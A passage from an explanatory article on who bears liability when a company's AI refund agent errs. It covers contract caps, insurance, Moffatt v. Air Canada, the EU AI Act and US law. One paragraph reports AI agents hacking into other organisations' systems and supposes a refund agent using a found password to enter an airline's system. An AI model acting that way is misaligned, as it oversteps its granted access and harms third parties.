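If a company breaks the policy, Anthropic may suspend its account and may refuse to cover an intellectual property claim that arises from the breach. The company also has to cover outsiders' claims against Anthropic over the forbidden use. The policy makes the qualified reviewer responsible for whether the decision is accurate and appropriate. If the company gives that reviewer three minutes per case and a screen without the relevant facts, the reviewer is in what Elish calls a moral crumple zone, held responsible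 for errors they had little chance of catching.

### A $900,000 loss

Suppose the travel company pays the provider $60,000 a year (50 cents per case) and paid the consultancy $250,000 for the build. For two months, the agent refunds extras that the company's terms exclude, such as hotel nights and seat reservations. It overpays by an average of $120 in 5,000 cases, a total of $600,000. The scaffold doesn't detect the error because it only checks that the refund is no higher than the full price paid. Finding the error and correcting the accounts costs another $100,000, and the company estimates that it lost $200,000 in bookings while the agent was switched off.

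In this example, the consultancy's contract has terms that are common in software projects. It limits liability to the project fee and excludes liability for indirect losses and for faults in other companies' services. The table shows the most that the travel company could recover, depending on the cause. Any account the consultancy has in this example serves only this client.

| Cause of the error | Who holds the account | Most the provider owes | Most the consultancy owes | Left with the travel company |
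|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fault on the provider's servers | Travel company | $60,000 | $0 | At least $840,000 |
| Fault on the provider's servers | Consultancy | $60,000, owed to the consultancy | $0, unless its contract says otherwise | $900,000, or $840,000 if the consultancy passes the money on |
| Missing check that the consultancy had promised | Either | $0 | $250,000 | At least $650,000 |
| Wrong policy document from the travel company | Either | $0 | $0 | $900,000 |

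All of these contracts exclude lost profits or revenue, so no claim can include the lost bookings. That leaves at most $700,000 in losses that could still be claimed, but the caps are so low that the exclusion doesn't change the amount recoverable in this case.

The provider's $60,000 is also a maximum, and it would probably pay less. Because the provider supplies the model "as is", the travel company would have to show that the provider broke some other promise and that this caused the 5,000 wrong refunds. The cause could be hard to prove, since customers affected by the Claude bugs of August 2025 could not identify the causes themselves. The company would have a stronger claim against the consultancy, because it could use traces to prove that the promised check never ran.

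If the consultancy ran twelve similar clients on one shared account, the 12-month fees would be $720,000 and the cap would rise accordingly. But a server fault would probably affect several of those clients at once, and their combined losses would be subject to a single cap.

### The accountability gap

In most of these cases, the travel company pays for a failure that someone else was better placed to prevent. An accountability gap exists when the party that answers for a failure isn't the one that could have foreseen, explained or prevented it.

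The philosopher Helen Nissenbaum argued in *Accountability in a Computerized Society* (1996) that so many people contribute to a computer system that nobody seems to be at fault when it causes harm. She called this the problem of "many hands", a term from political philosophy. She also criticised software companies for claiming ownership of their programs while disclaiming liability for them. The "as is" clauses in software contracts still disclaim this liability.

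Nissenbaum separated accountability from liability, the duty to pay compensation. If a provider paid the travel company $60,000 and explained nothing, it would have met its liability, but the travel company wouldn't know whether the fault could recur. A provider's detailed public account of its bugs is useful to customers even if the provider pays them nothing.

*Understanding Accountability in Algorithmic Supply Chains* (2023), by Jennifer Cobbe, Michael Veale and Jatinder Singh, extends the idea to AI that companies buy as a service. Several organisations, linked by flows of data, jointly produce the result, and each can see only a short way along the chain. The paper calls this limit the "accountability horizon". A manager can order every department in a single company to hand over its records, but no one has that authority over a provider, a consultancy and a travel company, so the contracts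 have to create it.

| Failure | Who controls the cause | Who could know first | Who pays |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fault on the provider's servers | Provider | Provider | Client, apart from at most a year's fees |
| Model retired after a notice that the client never saw | Provider sets the date; whoever maintains the scaffold can switch models | Account holder | Client, unless the builder had agreed to forward notices |
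| No proper check on the amount | Builder | Builder | Builder up to its cap, then the client |
| Expired policy in the document search | Whoever has to update the documents | Client, which changed the policy | Client, unless the builder had agreed to update the documents |
| Employee approves a wrong refund | Builder designs the screen; client sets the workload | Client, if it measures how many errors reviewers catch | Client |

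The gap is widest in the first row, where the client has neither control nor knowledge but still bears nearly all of the loss. It is much smaller in the last two rows. For example, a client that changes its refund policy without telling anyone has little reason to object to paying for the resulting loss.

### Why suppliers insist on caps

Suppliers have good reasons for limiting their liability. A model provider receives 50 cents for a case and doesn't know whether the text it returns will be used in a poem or to make a bank transfer. The travel company knows what is at stake and can reduce the risk with payment limits, holds and reviews. If the provider covered every loss, the travel company would have less reason to pay for those safeguards.

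Prices would also rise. If a $900,000 loss had a 2% chance of happening each year, covering it would cost the provider an average of $18,000 a year, or 30% of this client's fees. The provider can't estimate this probability for each client because it never sees what checks they run, so careful clients would pay part of the cost of covering careless ones.

A fault in a model can also affect thousands of clients on the same day. If 1,000 of them each lost $900,000, the provider would owe $900 million. A single claim could bankrupt a consultancy with 30 employees, and the client would then recover little and lose the people who understand its agent.

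These arguments justify having a cap, but they don't show that a year's fees is the right level for every kind of failure. The client's safeguards can reduce the damage from a server fault, but only the provider can find and repair the fault. A cap of $60,000 gives the provider little financial reason to do so for this client. Concern for its reputation adds some pressure. Anthropic published its detailed account of the August bugs even though its standard terms don't require it to. A client can't rely on that pressure when a fault affects only a few customers and never becomes public.

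### Terms worth negotiating

The travel company has far more influence over the consultancy, which wants its $250,000, than over the provider. It should therefore put most of its effort into the contract with the consultancy. Before signing, it should settle a few points that buyers' lawyers commonly raise.

The builder can easily give the client access to records. Lander & Rogers recommend a right to read the logs, and the contract can extend it to the instructions, settings and test results. The client also needs a right to have an outside programmer examine the scaffold after a serious failure. Providers offer much less. OpenAI's 2025 agreement entitled customers to a copy of its latest security audit once a year, on request, but not to an audit of their own.

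Change notices should cover the model, the instructions, the tools and the documents the agent searches. The builder could agree to give ten working days' warning of its own changes and to forward any message from the provider within two working days. Somebody also has to watch the provider's terms, because new terms can take effect 30 days after Anthropic posts them on its website, or as soon as AWS posts them.

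A stop right lets the client switch the agent off at any time without owing the builder compensation. It should also cover any volume-based fees, or the client will hesitate to switch off an agent that is issuing wrong refunds. The model provider may still require payment. Under OpenAI's 2025 agreement, for example, a customer that had committed to a minimum spend generally had to pay that amount even if it stopped using the service.

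Vendors usually promise that a system will be available, with a credit against fees if it isn't. These credits are much smaller than the client's loss. At $60,000 a year, the model costs about $7 an hour, so a full credit for 12 hours of downtime would be about $82, while roughly 170 customers would have waited for an answer. A promise of availability also doesn't cover whether refunds are correct.

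The client can ask for a service level on errors instead. Suppose the refund staff check 300 random cases each month, and the consultancy has promised an error rate of at most 1%. At a rate of exactly 1%, the staff would find three errors in an average month. If the contract requires free repairs whenever they find seven or more, an agent that just meets the promise will trigger the clause by chance about once in two and a half years. An agent with an error rate of 3% will trigger it in about four months out of five. The parties need to agree in advance on what counts as an error and who decides doubtful cases.

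A higher cap for particular losses is the hardest term to get. The travel company could ask the consultancy to accept liability of up to three times its fee for wrong payments caused by the scaffold, while the normal cap applies to everything else. In the earlier example, this would raise the possible recovery from $250,000 to $700,000, which is the whole loss except the missed bookings. The consultancy will charge more for this, and the higher cap helps the travel company only if the consultancy has the money or insurance to pay.

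When the builder belongs to the same group as the provider, the client should also check how the two contracts interact. Anthropic's cap covers Anthropic and its affiliates for any damages related to its terms. An affiliated builder might argue that the cap also covers its own mistakes, but the builder's contract can state that it doesn't.

### Insurance

Insurance could cover some of the losses that the contracts leave with the travel company, but ordinary policies are poorly suited to this kind of loss. General liability insurance mainly covers injuries and damaged property, whereas an overpaid refund is a purely financial loss. Cyber insurance mainly covers break-ins and lost data, and nobody broke in here. The consultancy's professional liability insurance is the most promising source because it covers clients' financial losses from negligent work. However, it pays only what the consultancy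 legally owes, so the $250,000 cap also limits the payout.

Insurers have also begun to exclude AI explicitly. Verisk, which writes standard policy wordings for American insurers, issued optional clauses for use from January 2026 that exclude generative AI from general liability cover. The insurer W. R. Berkley drafted a much broader exclusion for several kinds of policy, including professional liability, that applies to any actual or alleged use of AI. If the consultancy's insurer adds a clause like that, the consultancy has to pay any claim it excludes. The travel company should ask to see the policy's exclusions as well as the certificate.

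Other insurers sell cover specifically for AI. AIUC ties its insurance to certification of the agent, as it did for ElevenLabs. Armilla, another specialist, launched a policy with insurers at Lloyd's of London in 2025 that pays when an AI system performs worse than it did when the insurer first assessed it. The policy could pay if an agent's accuracy fell from 95% of cases to 85%, but not if it stayed at 90%, even though the agent would then mishandle 1,000 of the travel company's cases every month. The company would also need a reliable measurement from the start of the policy, which it can get from its acceptance test.

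A policy's wording can matter more than its amount of coverage. A policy may lapse if the provider replaces the model, or require human reviews that the company has stopped doing. The deductible, the part of each claim that the insured company pays itself, is especially important for an agent that makes many small errors. With a $10,000 deductible, the insurer would pay $590,000 of the $600,000 if it treated the 5,000 overpayments as one event, but nothing if it treated each $120 overpayment as a separate claim.

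## Who answers to the harmed customer in law

The caps and exclusions in these contracts bind only the companies that signed them, so an end customer can sue for the whole loss. The customer still needs a defendant and a legal ground.

This section uses two customers of the travel company as examples. The underpaid customer is the Lisbon traveller, who received €120 under an expired policy when the company owed €150. The misinformed customer asked the agent before booking whether a ticket would be refundable if their mother's illness got worse, and the agent said it would. The customer paid €240, the mother's condition worsened, and the staff refused a refund because the fare didn't allow one.

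If the refund policy is part of the terms of sale, the underpaid customer has the easier claim, because they can seek the missing €30 under the contract. The misinformed customer can't rely on those terms, which rule out a refund. This customer needs a rule that holds the company to what its agent wrote, and a small Canadian case supplies one.

### Moffatt v. Air Canada

On November 11, 2022, Jake Moffatt's grandmother died in Ontario. That day Moffatt looked on Air Canada's website for a flight from Vancouver to Toronto and asked the site's chatbot about bereavement fares, which are discounts for people travelling because of a death in the immediate family. The Civil Resolution Tribunal's *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024) records the chatbot's answer that a customer who had already travelled could apply for the lower fare within 90 days of the ticket's issue. The answer linked to a page with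 the opposite rule.

Moffatt paid $794.98 for the flight out and, five days later, $845.38 for the flight back (all amounts in this case are in Canadian dollars). In February 2023 an Air Canada employee admitted that the chatbot had used "misleading words", but the airline still did not refund the difference.

Air Canada argued, without explaining why, that it was not liable for information from its agents, servants or representatives, including a chatbot. The famous claim that the chatbot was a separate legal entity is the tribunal's reading of this argument. Tribunal member Christopher Rivers called it "a remarkable submission" and rejected it because a chatbot is part of a company's website, and the company is responsible for everything on that website.

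Moffatt won on negligent misrepresentation. This requires a claimant to prove that the company owed them a duty of care and carelessly gave them untrue or misleading information, and that they reasonably relied on it and lost money as a result. Air Canada owed a duty of care because it was selling Moffatt a service. The airline objected that the correct rule was on another page, but Rivers saw no reason why customers should check one part of a website against another. Air Canada's defence based on its conditions of carriage also failed, because it did not produce them.

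The tribunal awarded Moffatt $812.02, made up of $650.88 in damages, $36.14 in interest and $125 in fees. The damages were the difference between what Moffatt paid for the flights and the bereavement fare. The tribunal made two $10 arithmetic errors, both to Moffatt's disadvantage, so by its own figures the damages should have been $670.88.

The ruling carries little formal weight. Other courts don't have to follow it, and the tribunal decides small claims quickly. It held no oral hearing, and as far as the decision shows, neither side had a lawyer. In a message to other legal scholars titled *Moffatt v. Air Canada, 2024 BCCRT 149*, Hedley (2024) called the ruling "a low-level decision" with a rather superficial analysis.

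The analysis is least detailed on carelessness. Air Canada gave the tribunal no information about the nature of its chatbot, so Rivers had little to weigh against the wrong answer itself. The travel company could present its acceptance test and monthly samples to argue that it took reasonable care and that the misinformed customer met one of the rare remaining errors. A court might accept this, but if the company knows that its agent misleads one customer in a hundred, it also knows to expect about 100 misled customers a month.

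Anthropic's terms require a warning about false answers. This warning could make it less reasonable for a customer to rely on an answer, but probably not by much when the agent's job is to answer questions like the customer's.

In November 2026, the law firm Dickinson Wright advised readers in *It Wasn't Me, It Was My AI Agent* (2026) to expect American courts to reach the same result as *Moffatt*, but this was still a prediction. The best-known American rulings of 2025 and 2026 involve discrimination and physical harm, and they concern the companies that supply the AI.

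### Other grounds for a claim against the client

If a company makes it look as though a ticket-desk employee has the power to promise refunds, the employee's promise can commit the company even without its permission. Lawyers call this apparent authority. It fits software badly because the Restatement (Third) of Agency, an influential summary of American law, doesn't treat a computer program as a legal agent. The law firm Dickinson Wright points out that this hurts companies, since the program then counts as a tool of whoever uses it.

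Nearly every American state has also adopted a law under which software can make a binding contract without human review. Under such a law, a company whose refund agent offers a €100 voucher probably has to honour it if the customer accepts. But courts generally don't enforce an offer that the other side knew was a mistake, so a customer who tricks the agent into selling a $1,000 trip for $0 might not be able to enforce the sale.

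Consumer protection law lets public authorities act without waiting for a customer to sue, which matters for the underpaid customer because hardly anyone goes to court alone over €30. In the United States, the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) and state attorneys general can pursue unfair or deceptive practices. Forkast reports that the FTC said in a March 2026 policy statement that existing law is sufficient to cover AI agents. EU law bans businesses from misleading consumers about their right to a refund, and consumer organisations can sue on behalf of many people at once.

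A customer can also trigger a legal duty by telling the AI agent something. Under EU law, an airline, its agent or a tour operator that learns at least 48 hours before departure that a passenger needs a wheelchair must tell the airport. Suppose a customer mentions the wheelchair while asking about a refund, but the scaffold has no tool for recording the request, so nobody meets the passenger. The company may have broken the law even though it handled the refund correctly. A request for a copy of one's personal data likewise starts a one-month deadline under the GDPR, even if it arrives in a refund chat.

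Banks face the same problem. The US Consumer Financial Protection Bureau warned in *Chatbots in consumer finance* (2023) that a chatbot may fail to recognise that a customer is invoking a federal right. A builder can reduce this risk by working with the client's lawyers to list such requests and having the scaffold escalate them, but the list must be ready before launch.

### When the builder or model provider is liable directly

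A customer might prefer to sue the consultancy or the model provider, for example if the travel company has gone bankrupt. The most important test of a vendor's direct liability is *Mobley v. Workday*, a hiring case in a California federal court.

Workday sells software that employers use to screen job applicants. Plaintiffs suing the company allege that its AI tools ranked applicants and sometimes rejected them automatically, disadvantaging older people, people with disabilities and some racial groups. Workday replied that it was not the applicants' employer. The court let the claims proceed in 2024 because American discrimination statutes also cover an employer's agent, which in law means a person or company that acts for another. Akin's *Court Allows Discrimination Claims Against AI Hiring Tool to Proceed* explains that the plaintiffs had plausibly alleged that employers delegated rejecting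 and advancing candidates to Workday.

The court has not decided whether Workday's tools discriminated. On May 16, 2025, it preliminarily certified a collective action for age discrimination, which lets applicants aged 40 or over join the case, according to Maynard Nexsen's *Emerging Liability for AI-Driven Hiring Tools*. In January 2026 Workday argued that the age-discrimination statute doesn't protect applicants from practices that are neutral on paper but disadvantage older people, HR Dive reported. The court issued an order on March 6, but Bussing, in *What the Court Actually did in Mobley v. Workday*, summarises its effect as "not much, carry on". The plaintiffs filed a third amended complaint three weeks later, according to Chang (2026) in *Algorithm as Agent*.

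The theory is hard to apply to refunds. It depends on statutes that extend an employer's duties to its agents, and contract law doesn't make the consultancy owe the underpaid customer €30. The theory would be more relevant if the refund agent treated customers with disabilities worse than others and a discrimination statute covered companies acting for the seller. Even then, it would fit Workday better than the consultancy, because Workday runs a continuing service that screens applicants, while the consultancy built software and left.

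The customer could also sue for negligence, arguing that the consultancy carelessly left out a check or that the model provider released a model it should have known was unreliable. But courts in English-speaking countries are reluctant to award damages for purely financial losses unless the defendant had a close relationship with the claimant. Air Canada had such a relationship with Moffatt, but the model provider doesn't know that the misinformed customer exists.

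American courts have also begun to treat AI systems as products. In *Garcia v. Character Technologies*, a 2025 case over a teenager's death, a federal court in Florida allowed product liability claims against a chatbot company to go forward. But product liability usually excludes purely financial losses, so it wouldn't help a customer seeking a refund.

### Proof and missing records

The table shows what each claim requires in practice.

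| Claim | What the customer has to prove | Who has the evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Breach of contract by the travel company | The refund terms, the cancelled flight and the amount received | Mostly the customer |
| Negligent misrepresentation by the travel company | What the agent wrote, a lack of care, reasonable reliance and a loss | The customer has the chat, if they saved it; the company has the trace and test results |
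| Negligence by the consultancy or model provider | A duty towards the customer, a careless act or omission, and a loss it caused | Mostly the consultancy and the model provider |

Moffatt had a screenshot of the chatbot's answer. A customer without one has only their memory, and the company may hold the only copy of the conversation.

Missing records can count against a company. If a party fails to produce relevant evidence without a sufficient explanation, a court may draw an adverse inference, which means it assumes the evidence would have hurt that party's case. The Civil Resolution Tribunal drew one against Air Canada over the price of a bereavement fare. Moffatt recalled an employee quoting about $380 per flight, the airline produced no other figure, and the tribunal accepted $380.

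The misinformed customer could ask for the same inference if the travel company can't produce the chat. The company would probably have a sufficient explanation if it deleted the chat on a normal schedule before anyone complained, but not if it deleted it after a complaint. Saying that the consultancy has the logs is also a weak excuse, because the company chose to leave them there. Full traces can help the company too, since they may be the only way to show that a customer altered a screenshot or left out the agent's next message.

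### The EU AI Act

The AI Act, the EU's main law on AI, imposes duties on the companies that supply and use AI systems. An amending law, the Digital Omnibus on AI, postponed some of these duties. The amending law was published on July 24, 2026, according to Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published* (2026).

Osborne Clarke's *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), a marked-up version of the Act, defines a provider as anyone who develops an AI system, or has one developed, and puts it on the market or into service under their own name. A deployer is anyone who uses a system under their own authority in the course of business. The travel company had its agent developed and runs it under its own name, so it is probably both provider and deployer. If it had subscribed to a refund agent that the consultancy sells under its own brand, it would be only the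 deployer. The company that trained the model is a model provider, which is a separate category with its own duties for general-purpose models.

This matters because the provider must tell customers that they are dealing with AI, unless it is obvious. It must do so clearly and no later than the first interaction. The duty has applied since August 2, 2026, according to *EU Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026). Providers of systems that generate text must also mark the output in a machine-readable way, and those with systems already on the market had until December 2. The travel company should ask the consultancy whether anyone has marked the agent's replies this way.

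The Act's strictest duties apply to high-risk systems, mainly those used for listed purposes such as hiring or judging whether someone can repay a loan. Refunds are not on the list, but if the travel company extended its agent to decide which customers are creditworthy enough to pay for a holiday in instalments, the agent would probably become high-risk. The company would then become the provider, even if it had previously been only a deployer, because it changed the system's purpose. A company also becomes the provider if it puts its own name on a high-risk system or substantially modifies one.

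The original provider must then share documents, known weaknesses and technical access with the new provider, unless it had clearly ruled out changing its system into a high-risk system. A consultancy can easily put this exclusion in its handover documents, and the client may not notice until it needs the help.

For a high-risk system, both the provider and the deployer must keep the automatic logs they control for at least six months, unless another law says otherwise. The deployer must assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support. It must also monitor the system, suspend its use if the system appears to present a risk as defined in the Act, and report serious incidents. These duties were due to start in August 2026, but for the listed purposes they now apply from December 2, 2027, according to *Digital Omnibus on Artificial Intelligence*, a page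 by the Slovenian regulator AKOS.

None of this gets either customer their money. The Act relies on regulators and fines, and it doesn't require the company to keep logs of ordinary refunds. The European Commission proposed a separate directive on AI liability but withdrew it in 2025, so claims like these remain mostly a matter of national law (Micallef Grimaud, 2026, *The EU's Approach To AI Liability*).

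### The new Product Liability Directive

EU countries must apply the European Parliament and Council's *Directive on liability for defective products* (2024) from December 9, 2026. It makes manufacturers liable without proof of carelessness and treats software as a product, even when customers use it over the internet. A provider under the AI Act counts as a manufacturer. So does a company that has a product designed for it or puts its own name on one, which could make the travel company the manufacturer of its own agent. An injured person can also sue the maker of a defective component, such as the model.

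Neither of the travel company's customers can recover their loss under the directive, however, because the missing €30 and the €240 ticket are purely financial losses. The directive covers only death and injury (including medically recognised psychological harm), damaged property, and destroyed or corrupted data that the person didn't use professionally. The company can't use it to recover overpaid refunds either, since the directive protects only natural persons. Claims under contract law and other national rules remain available.

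Suppose instead that the agent tells a customer with diabetes to put their insulin in the hold, where it freezes, and the customer falls ill. That is a physical injury, but the directive doesn't treat information as a product, so the manufacturer could argue that the harm came from bad advice. In 2021 the EU's Court of Justice accepted a similar argument under the old rules, in a case about a newspaper's incorrect health tip. Courts will have to decide how much it matters that an AI system, unlike a printed column, generates its advice on the spot.

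Where the directive applies, it helps claimants who can't see inside the system. Once a claim is plausible, a court can order the manufacturer to disclose relevant evidence, in an understandable form if necessary and with protection for trade secrets. If the manufacturer fails to comply, the court presumes that the product was defective. The court also presumes a defect if the product obviously malfunctioned or broke a mandatory safety rule meant to prevent the harm in question. The directive's introduction gives the example of a product that lacks logging required by law.

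If the technology makes proof excessively difficult even after disclosure, the claimant only has to show that a defect, or its link to the harm, is likely. The claimant doesn't have to explain how the AI works. The manufacturer can rebut all of these presumptions, and would naturally use good traces to do so.

A manufacturer also can't escape liability by showing that the defect arose after launch if software or an update under its control caused it. Contracts can't limit what the manufacturer owes an injured person, but they can shift the loss between companies afterwards. For example, a company that builds a small firm's software into its product may agree not to seek repayment from that firm. A client should check a small consultancy's contract for such a clause.

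The new rules cover only products that reach the market or enter service after December 9, 2026, according to the European Parliament's *Liability for defective products*. The travel company's existing agent therefore stays under the old directive, though a substantial later change can bring it under the new one. Moving to a new model might count as substantial if it alters how the agent performs and adds risks that nobody had assessed.

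National laws were also late. In June 2026, only Hungary had adopted one and ten other countries had published drafts, according to Jones Day's *The Revised EU Product Liability Directive*. Matheson's *The New EU Product Liability Directive* (2026) noted that Ireland still had no published draft on December 4. A customer generally can't sue a private company under a directive that their country has not yet put into national law.

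Britain may follow. In October its Law Commission proposed treating software as a product, but the final recommendations are not expected until late 2027, according to The Legal 500's *Your Software Is About To Become A “Product”* (2026).

### Rules in the United States

California has barred Air Canada's argument. Under *Civil Code section 1714.46*, enacted through the bill AB 316 and in force since January 1, 2026, a defendant who developed, modified or used an AI system can't argue in its defence that the AI caused the harm autonomously. The law firm Baker Botts describes the rule as "narrow but targeted".

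If the misinformed customer sued in California, the travel company, the consultancy and the model provider could not defend themselves by arguing that the agent acted autonomously. Each could still argue that it didn't cause the harm, couldn't have foreseen it, or was less at fault than the others. The travel company could point to the missing check, and the consultancy could point to the fare rules it received. The customer would still need legal grounds for the claim, because the statute only removes that defence.

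A proposed federal law covers a different kind of harm, hacking by AI agents. Senators Josh Hawley and Chris Murphy announced the AI Agent Accountability Act on October 1, 2026, after OpenAI's agents broke into other organisations' systems. MeriTalk's *Hawley, Murphy Introduce Bipartisan Bill to Hold AI Agents Liable for Hacking* reports that the bill would make a company liable if it knowingly runs an agent that recklessly causes damage by hacking. Developers would face civil and criminal liability if they had reason to know that an agent could hack and failed to take reasonable precautions.

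The bill would not cover wrong refund advice. It could apply if the refund agent found an airline's password in an email, used it to look up a cancelled flight, and damaged the airline's system in the process. The bill faces some resistance because President Trump has repeatedly rejected additional AI regulation.

Financial regulators have a simpler approach, which predates AI agents. A bank that hands work to a supplier keeps the same legal responsibility as if it did the work itself. The Federal Reserve and two other federal bank regulators set this out in joint guidance in June 2023, which also expects the bank to investigate the supplier beforehand, monitor it, use the contract to secure access to information, and plan for the end of the relationship. The guidance covers suppliers in general, so it also applies when a consultancy builds an agent that handles disputed card payments.

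The guidance is a useful model for the travel company, because a bank that followed it would have planned for the consultancy's departure before signing the contract. But the travel company isn't a bank, and the guidance gives its customers no claim.

### Client or model provider

The law mostly makes the travel company answerable to the underpaid and misinformed customers. This makes sense because the customers know who sold them the ticket, but not which model wrote the answer. The company also chose to use an agent, profits from it, sets the refund policy and can correct a wrong payment the same day. If customers had to prove whether the model, the scaffold or an expired document was at fault, almost nobody would claim €30.

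When AI causes harm, "it's the people who made it who should be responsible", Hawley told a Senate hearing, according to MeriTalk's *Hawley Calls for New AI Regulations, Liability Rules*. He would also hold users liable if they deploy agents recklessly. He was talking about crashed hospitals and banks, but the argument also has some force for small losses. Suppose a fault on the model provider's servers leads 1,000 client companies to underpay 100 customers each by €30. The total loss is €3 million. If €500,000 of better monitoring would have prevented the loss, the provider should have paid for it. But each client owes its customers only €3,000, which is too little to justify suing the provider, so the provider saves money by not paying for the monitoring.

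The expired refund policy is the opposite case. An employee of the travel company could have replaced the document in ten minutes, so making the model provider pay for that mistake would not prevent similar ones.

Customers are best served when the client compensates them first and can then recover the money from whoever controlled the cause of the harm. The Product Liability Directive comes close to this for physical harm, since the injured person can claim in full from any liable manufacturer, which can then seek repayment from the others. For financial losses, the client can usually recover only what its contracts allow. One remedy would be to forbid model providers from capping what they owe business clients for faults in the providers' own systems that the clients could neither detect nor prevent. This would be better than making providers directly liable to every customer, because they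 would then have to defend thousands of small claims about refund policies they have never seen. The client would still have to prove the fault, which is hard without the provider's records, so the rule would also need a duty of disclosure like the one in the directive.
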